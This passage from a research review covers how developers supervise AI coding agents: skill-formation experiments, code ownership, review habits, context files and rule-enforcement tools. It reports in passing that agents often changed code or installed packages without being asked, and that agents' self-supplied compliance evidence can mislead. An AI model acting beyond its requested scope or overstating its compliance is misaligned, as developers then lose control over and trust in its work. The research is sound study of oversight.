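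For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, participants knew the quiz was coming but were also encouraged to work as fast as possible.

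The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

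| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
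| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and took no longer. Those who kept sending it their errors learned less and took longer. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the effect isn't limited to beginners, at least for a library that is new to everyone. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they would know a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because using one takes less thought than writing questions for a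 chatbot.

Balepur and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a later replication with a real agent, and its results point in the same direction, although it tested students on their own code rather than on a new skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that experiments have repeatedly shown that AI improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided ability flat or lower, and that the effect depends heavily on how they interact with it. It also cautions that these experiments don't show that AI is eroding learning at scale, because real-world usage data don't record what people can do alone.

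Many developers say they learn from AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers. Of these, 36.9% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them, and some described learning new skills along the way. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 64.2% said AI had helped them significantly in learning new concepts, and the same share named declining skills or problem-solving as a challenge they had experienced. The same developer could experience both, learning the basics of several new technologies while getting worse at tracking down bugs.

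Two programmers can also produce the same AI-assisted work but learn different amounts from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and checked which of them qualified for supervised competitions that ban AI. The results fit the idea that people qualify if they use AI to support their practice but not if they use it to replace practice. The study was observational, and solving contest puzzles is very different from maintaining a company's software.

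### Who feels responsible

Developers may take less care of code that doesn't feel like theirs. In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), each participant programmed with three levels of AI autonomy. The AI gave minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level.

With each increase in AI help, participants felt less that the code belonged to them. When the AI moved from minimal help to substantial suggestions, they felt less responsible for the code but still identified with it about as much as before. Their identification dropped sharply only when the AI wrote everything, and even then they felt some responsibility.

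Participants grew less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers, but at every level they were about equally willing to explain how they had made the code and to accept accountability for it in a live system. This is somewhat encouraging, but the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and a developer who accepts blame for a fault may still be unable to find it.

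Studies of students also find a weaker sense of ownership. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% among those who hadn't. Much of that difference may simply reflect that the AI had written some of the code. A greater worry is that students may know little about work they are answerable for. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written both the specification and the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and they rated their knowledge of it lower than anything else the researchers asked about. Students who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership and reported knowing it better. Reading may have increased both, or students who already cared about the project may have read more.

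It is unknown whether weaker ownership leads to worse software. The evidence that it does consists of remarks like that of an interviewee in Jahan and colleagues' study, who said heavily AI-written code "basically belongs to no one anymore".

### What better models might change

Better models should make fewer outright mistakes, but cleaner code doesn't follow automatically. Orlanski and colleagues' results for successive models from two companies went in different directions:

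| Model | Average erosion |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The figures suggest that structural decay can shrink substantially from one model to the next, but also that a company can release more capable models without reducing it. Ghimire and Damian cite another study in which more capable models tended to write more bloated code whose parts depended more heavily on each other. Security may improve faster, because a vulnerability is a definite fault that companies can train models to avoid and look for.

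Developers lose understanding and skill when they do less of the work themselves. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, they have fewer reasons to open the code. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants thought that their own programming errors had taught them where to look for faults later, and they would make fewer of those errors with a better agent.

Better models could still reduce cognitive debt, because a team needs to understand less of a system if an agent can reliably explain and repair any part of it. This works for questions that can be answered from the code. An agent could explain how the export feature stores its files, but it couldn't say how long the company meant to keep them if nobody had ever decided.

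## What careful supervisors do differently

No developer can examine every choice an agent makes, so careful supervisors have to decide which choices to make themselves and which results to check. Researchers have watched experienced developers do this and asked them what works. Few studies compare outcomes, so researchers have much less evidence about whether these habits lead to better software.

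### How experienced developers work with agents

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them (*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, 2025). All had at least three years of professional experience, with a median of nine. They chose their own tasks and used their usual tools. Five worked on production software, three on research and development, and the rest on open-source or personal projects. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers, who averaged almost 13 years of experience.

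Eleven of the 13 developers were doing more than debugging, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, the agent carried out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer described a new feature in detail, listed three steps for building it, and told the agent to do only the first.

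Nine developers, all working on familiar kinds of software, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Five revised the code by prompting the agent again, and four edited it by hand. One of those four expected hand editing to save time because they wouldn't have to explain everything again later. Another developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing system fitted together.

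The remaining three were working outside their own fields and didn't necessarily read the code. They set the requirements, watched what the agent decided and tried out the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install outside packages.

Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control agents and don't vibe code. That fits the nine who reviewed everything, but the other three came close to vibe coding, although they supervised in other ways. Those three also read least on the tasks they understood least, where a bad choice would be hardest to notice. All the participants knew that researchers were watching, so some may have read more carefully than usual. The study didn't measure the quality of the finished software, so it can't show whether the careful developers got better results.

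In the survey, respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned directing the requirements or architecture. The researchers sought out AI enthusiasts by contacting people active in AI-related GitHub projects, so these answers may not represent developers in general.

### Which tasks they hand over

The survey also asked which tasks developers preferred to do with and without agents. The researchers counted how many responses described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable:

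| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
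| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human decisions | 0 | 12 |

Respondents answered in their own words, so the counts include only people who happened to mention a task. The counts still show a clear preference for delegating work that a developer can describe exactly. Respondents disagreed most about planning, partly because developers can plan with an agent without letting it decide. One observed developer, for example, asked the agent to challenge and double-check a proposal.

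Agents have improved considerably since autumn 2025, so they can probably handle more complex work now. One developer in the study had already used agents to finish in three days a migration that he thought would have taken him two weeks, and he knew of no bugs in the result. Their limits on business logic may last longer, because even a better model has no access to a customer agreement that nobody has written down.

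### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues offer a more general account of how supervision is organised. After watching 19 developers complete a task, they asked each one to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. Most had between three and seven years of experience, and their tasks ranged from fixing order bugs in a trading system to adding dialogue to a game. The researchers combined the diagrams with their observations to produce seven stages:

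| Stage | What the developer does | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and criteria for success, and revises them | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits | Wait or Review, or a new Plan if the work is badly off course |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Reads the code, runs tests or tries the feature | Teach, Manual Fix or the next task |
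| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in a context file or other lasting instructions (optional) | The next Plan |

In Sheridan's older account of supervisory control, an operator first makes a plan and then teaches it to the machine by translating it into commands. Coding agents can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the developers mostly planned and taught at the same time. They taught the agent as a separate step only when something needed correcting.

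The loops in the framework show how work at one stage affects another. If a developer leaves a requirement out of the plan, they may have to explain it during the Teach stage, after the agent has built the wrong thing. One participant said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the agent's guesses became visible only in review. A good plan therefore reduces the need for review but doesn't remove it.

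The framework describes what developers do and doesn't rank their methods. Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how the participants divided their work.

The researchers then used the framework to study 102 Reddit discussions from mid-2026, with almost 13,000 comments. These discussions are a good source of practical ideas, but the people posting rarely measured whether their suggestions worked.

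### Settling the design and asking for assumptions

Developers on Reddit put a lot of effort into planning so they would have less to monitor and correct later. Some told the agent what it must not do as well as what its goals were, or named the only files it could change. One recommended a one-line definition of done, for example that a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file changes. The agent or the developer can check whether the work meets such a definition, but an instruction like "keep it simple" is open to interpretation.

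Some developers tested the plan before any coding began. They had the agent interview them about missing details, or asked two models for separate plans and used the differences to find weak assumptions. With a single plan, its choices can look like the only options. If one plan builds a file on demand and another builds it in the background, the developer can see there is a decision to make.

Experienced developers may also be better at turning a rough idea into requirements. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (Lin and Zou, 2026) compared 28 teachers and trainee teachers who had no programming background with 10 developers who regularly used AI coding tools. Each had 30 minutes to build an educational web application. Many teachers worked out what they wanted only after seeing a working page. The developers looked for ambiguities first, set criteria for success and considered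 what the AI could build. One said that having the AI ask clarifying questions improved their understanding of the problem.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the developers worked from requirements that teachers had already produced. Starting with a prototype can also be a sensible way to find out what to build when a prototype takes only minutes to make. It is riskier if the prototype becomes the product and nobody reviews the choices the agent made.

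There is limited evidence that settling the design first improves results. The main evidence is that Aporia's users held fewer false beliefs and that agents completed more tasks when they had to ask questions. Developers report asking for alternative plans, but these reports don't show that doing so helps. Park and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether more planning reduces later correction.

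### Giving the agent less at a time

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent to work on 33 real bug reports and feature requests. The issues came from established open-source projects to which the developers had already contributed, and each session lasted about an hour. The developers resolved 16 issues to their own satisfaction and abandoned four for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as doubting that the reported problem was real. Excluding those four, they resolved 55% of the remaining 29.

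Some participants asked the agent to solve the whole issue at once. Others divided the issue into smaller tasks and moved to the next task only when they were satisfied with the previous one. Those who worked in steps were more successful, as were those who kept refining the agent's output.

This is the most direct evidence for limiting the size of each task, but two other habits may also have contributed to the difference. Participants who worked in steps read existing code on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the others. They also gave the agent knowledge from their own experience in 64% of their requests for code changes, compared with 47%.

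The difficulty of the issues may have mattered too. One participant trusted the agent with self-contained issues but gave it more direction when an issue involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, participants who worked in steps had the harder issues, which would make their greater success more impressive. The researchers didn't assign the methods at random. They also counted an issue as resolved when the developer was satisfied, so some solutions may have contained faults.

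Developers used an average of 11.0 prompts per issue when they worked in steps, compared with 7.0 when they handed over the whole issue. The four extra prompts are worthwhile if they prevent a long search through the wrong solution, but not if the agent would have got everything right the first time. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current agents can handle much larger tasks, so the best step size has probably grown. A step should still be small enough for the developer to understand the result before building on it.

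### Writing rules down and making the agent follow them

A context file saves developers from repeating instructions only if it is accurate and the agent follows it. Ghimire and Damian found that context files are much more reliable about where code is than about which parts may depend on which others. They checked 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects and found an error rate similar to that of documentation written for people. When moving code made a reference out of date, the reference was usually corrected in the same change or not at all.

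The dependency rules that existing code broke don't look like reactions to agents' mistakes. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One project told agents not to use an interface library because the team was removing it, but the code still used it in 132 places. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such rules state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

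The research reviewed is mixed on whether context files help. In one study, agents with the files took less time and produced less text. Other studies found higher costs and little or no improvement in how many tasks agents completed. Specific prohibitions, such as not reorganising unrelated code, seem more useful than general descriptions of the project. Agents also follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on.

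Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve that last problem with ZORO, a tool that makes an agent account for each rule as it works. ZORO first adds the relevant rules to the steps of the agent's plan. If the developer has marked a rule as strict, the agent can't complete a step with that rule until it submits evidence that it followed the rule, such as code or a test. The developer can comment on this evidence, and ZORO uses the comments to suggest clearer rules.

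The researchers tested the tool on nine programming tasks, each done once in four ways:

| What the agent had | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| A context file with the rules | 51% | 64% |
| The context file and a requirement to mark steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules added to the plan as well | 68% | 61% |
| Rules added to the plan and evidence required | 80% | 77% |

Chance doesn't easily explain the increase in the share of rules followed from 51% to 80%, though it could explain the differences in features completed. With the full tool, the agent used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

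ZORO helped most with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before it makes a certain choice. The agent followed 35% of these rules normally and 87% with the full tool, while its compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues think this is because an agent can pick up coding conventions from existing code, but can't learn from that code that it must ask the user. This makes the tool promising for design decisions, since a team could require the agent to ask before it decides who can see customer data.

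Twelve experienced users of coding agents then tried ZORO on two tasks each. The agent correctly applied 78% of the rules they enforced on the first task and, after they clarified some of the rules, 94% on the second. In one case, the agent obeyed a rule against exposing personal information by removing an ID field that the developer needed. She then added a list of what counted as personal, a decision she might not otherwise have known she needed to make.

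Five participants said the tool increased their mental load. The agent itself supplies the evidence that it followed the rules, and Ma and colleagues warn that this evidence can create false confidence. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on it instead of checking the code, though another participant thought such proof meant "you don't have to look inside the codebase". The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether users noticed faults that the rules didn't cover.

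Some developers on Reddit use something simpler: hooks, which are small programs that run automatically whenever the agent takes a certain action. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so that the agent received any failure report before building on the faulty code. A hook is more reliable than a written reminder, but it works only for rules that a program can check.

Developers may also overlook controls they already have. Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 56 professional developers about 33 possible settings, such as restrictions on which libraries or files an assistant could use. Almost three quarters of their ratings were positive, but only about a third of their answers indicated that they knew of the setting in their own tools.

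### Reading the diff and seeing where it fits

Kumar and colleagues found that developers looked at the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code and read the agent's explanation after only 31%. This is sensible because an explanation can leave out a change that the diff shows. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked it to. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed also said that agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files or installing packages. Developers can see such additions in the diff, but tests of the requested feature may not reveal them.

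It is harder to show that reading diffs leads to better software. Developers who inspected diffs were also less likely to let agents take certain risky actions without close review, but they may be more careful people in general. None of these studies randomly assigned developers to read or skip diffs. In the experiments on review, people sometimes missed faults in code they had read, so reading works best when the developer has a particular question in mind.

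A diff also doesn't show how the changed lines affect the rest of the program. Chou and colleagues' tool, Vibe-GUIDE, adds a map of the project beside the chat window. The map shows up to eight main parts of the project, each named after what it does, such as "Budget Tracking & Alerts", with labelled arrows showing how they work together. A part blinks while the agent is working on it and stays highlighted afterwards if the agent changed it.

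The researchers randomly gave the map to eight of 16 developers, while the other eight used the same agent without it. Everyone made three changes to a program that converts plain text into web pages, each building on the last. They then answered questions about the code, which they could still look at:

| Result | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
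| Group's points for how parts relate | 37 | 27 |
| Group's points for exact locations in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Median extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |

The map didn't clearly improve developers' overall understanding, and both groups scored low. It may have helped them understand how parts of the program relate, which is harder to look up than the location of a function. It may also have helped them keep up their pace as the project changed, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. With only eight people in each group, both results need repeating. A language model scored the answers, and no human independently checked the scores.

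Developers with the map trusted the agent slightly less than the others did, yet all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The tests provided with the tasks passed, which may have reassured them. The developers with the map made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat and mostly used the map to look around. A map like this can help a reviewer decide which parts of a diff to read closely, but the reviewer still has to read them.

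### Testing the requirement most likely to fail

In a targeted test, a developer thinks of a specific way the software could be wrong, such as ignoring a refund, and tries to make it happen. The best support for targeted tests comes from the experiment with silent defects. In most cases where a defect remained, participants had made only required or general checks.

The teachers whom Lin and Zou observed tested their applications lightly and by hand. One checked that a quiz moved on after the first question but didn't try all the wrong answers. The developers divided their applications into parts, tested each part separately and had AI write tests for normal use. They didn't read the code line by line either, and one complained that AI-written code looked so clean that it was hard to know where to look for errors.

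But the teachers noticed problems that a programmer might not have tested for. One rejected red feedback because it would feel too much like an error message to children. Another worried that young pupils would lose patience with slow responses in class, and decided that the application should be used after school. Choosing a good test takes knowledge of the users as well as of code. The study didn't compare how many faults remained in the finished applications, so it doesn't show how much the developers' more systematic testing helped.

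### Stopping when one can't judge

A developer who can't tell whether the agent's work is right can find someone who knows the subject, learn enough to judge it, or limit the harm a mistake could do. A trainee teacher in Lin and Zou's study gave up on building an AI tutor for every student and made a course instead, partly, it seems, because of doubts about how to build and test such a tutor. Giving up may have been too cautious for a prototype, but the same doubts would be a good reason not to give an untested tutor to a class.

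Developers don't find it easy to stop an agent once it is working. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants stopped the agent early after only 11% of prompts and returned to an earlier version of the conversation in 15% of issues. One participant said afterwards that continuing to ask for fixes could mean following the agent down the wrong path, and that it would be better to explain the task again or go back.

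Stopping is a reported practice, but no study here measures whether it leads to better results. There is still a reasonable argument for it. Another prompt may change the code without helping the developer judge it, and a developer who keeps prompting until the output looks right may end up with code that has errors they can't see.

Some developers also do a little of the work themselves so they can still judge it later. One Reddit user periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

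### The export request, with the time counted

In the export example, the careful developer had already limited exports to team owners, excluded colleagues' notes and set files to expire after seven days. She could use the remaining practices as follows.

Before any coding, she asks the agent to list its assumptions and suggest another way to deliver the file. If the list shows that the export would include customer records that users have deleted but the database still holds, she tells the agent to leave them out. She then gives it three separate tasks: the permission check, the export and the deletion of old files. She also adds a rule to the project's context file that an agent must ask before building any feature that sends customer data outside the application.

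When the diff arrives, she reads the deletion code as closely as the permission check and the list of fields. When she tests as an ordinary user, she now also opens the download address directly, because hiding the button doesn't necessarily block the address. She also tries an owner's emailed link from another account and checks that an eight-day-old file is gone. She can't tell whether the company's backups keep copies longer, so she asks the engineer who runs them.

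As an invented but plausible estimate, this might take an extra hour:

| Practice | Extra minutes |
|---|---|
| Settle the open questions, including one with the colleague who handles contracts | 15 |
| Ask for assumptions and an alternative, and read the answer | 5 |
| Divide the work into three tasks | 10 |
| Write the rule | 5 |
| Read the most important parts of the diff | 10 |
| Test who can download the file and when it disappears | 10 |
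| Ask about the backups | 5 |
| **Total** | **60** |

If a serious mistake about access or deletion would take 20 hours to fix, an extra hour of checking saves time on average when it prevents such a mistake in more than one of every 20 similar features. Counting the harm to customers would justify checking even when mistakes are rarer. If writing the feature by hand would have taken four hours longer than using an agent without supervision, the developer still saves three hours after the extra hour of checking.

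A careful developer wouldn't spend an hour supervising an AI assistant's change to a button's wording. If she had only 20 minutes for a file-export feature, she could decide who may download the file and how long it stays on the server, then test that the code follows both decisions.
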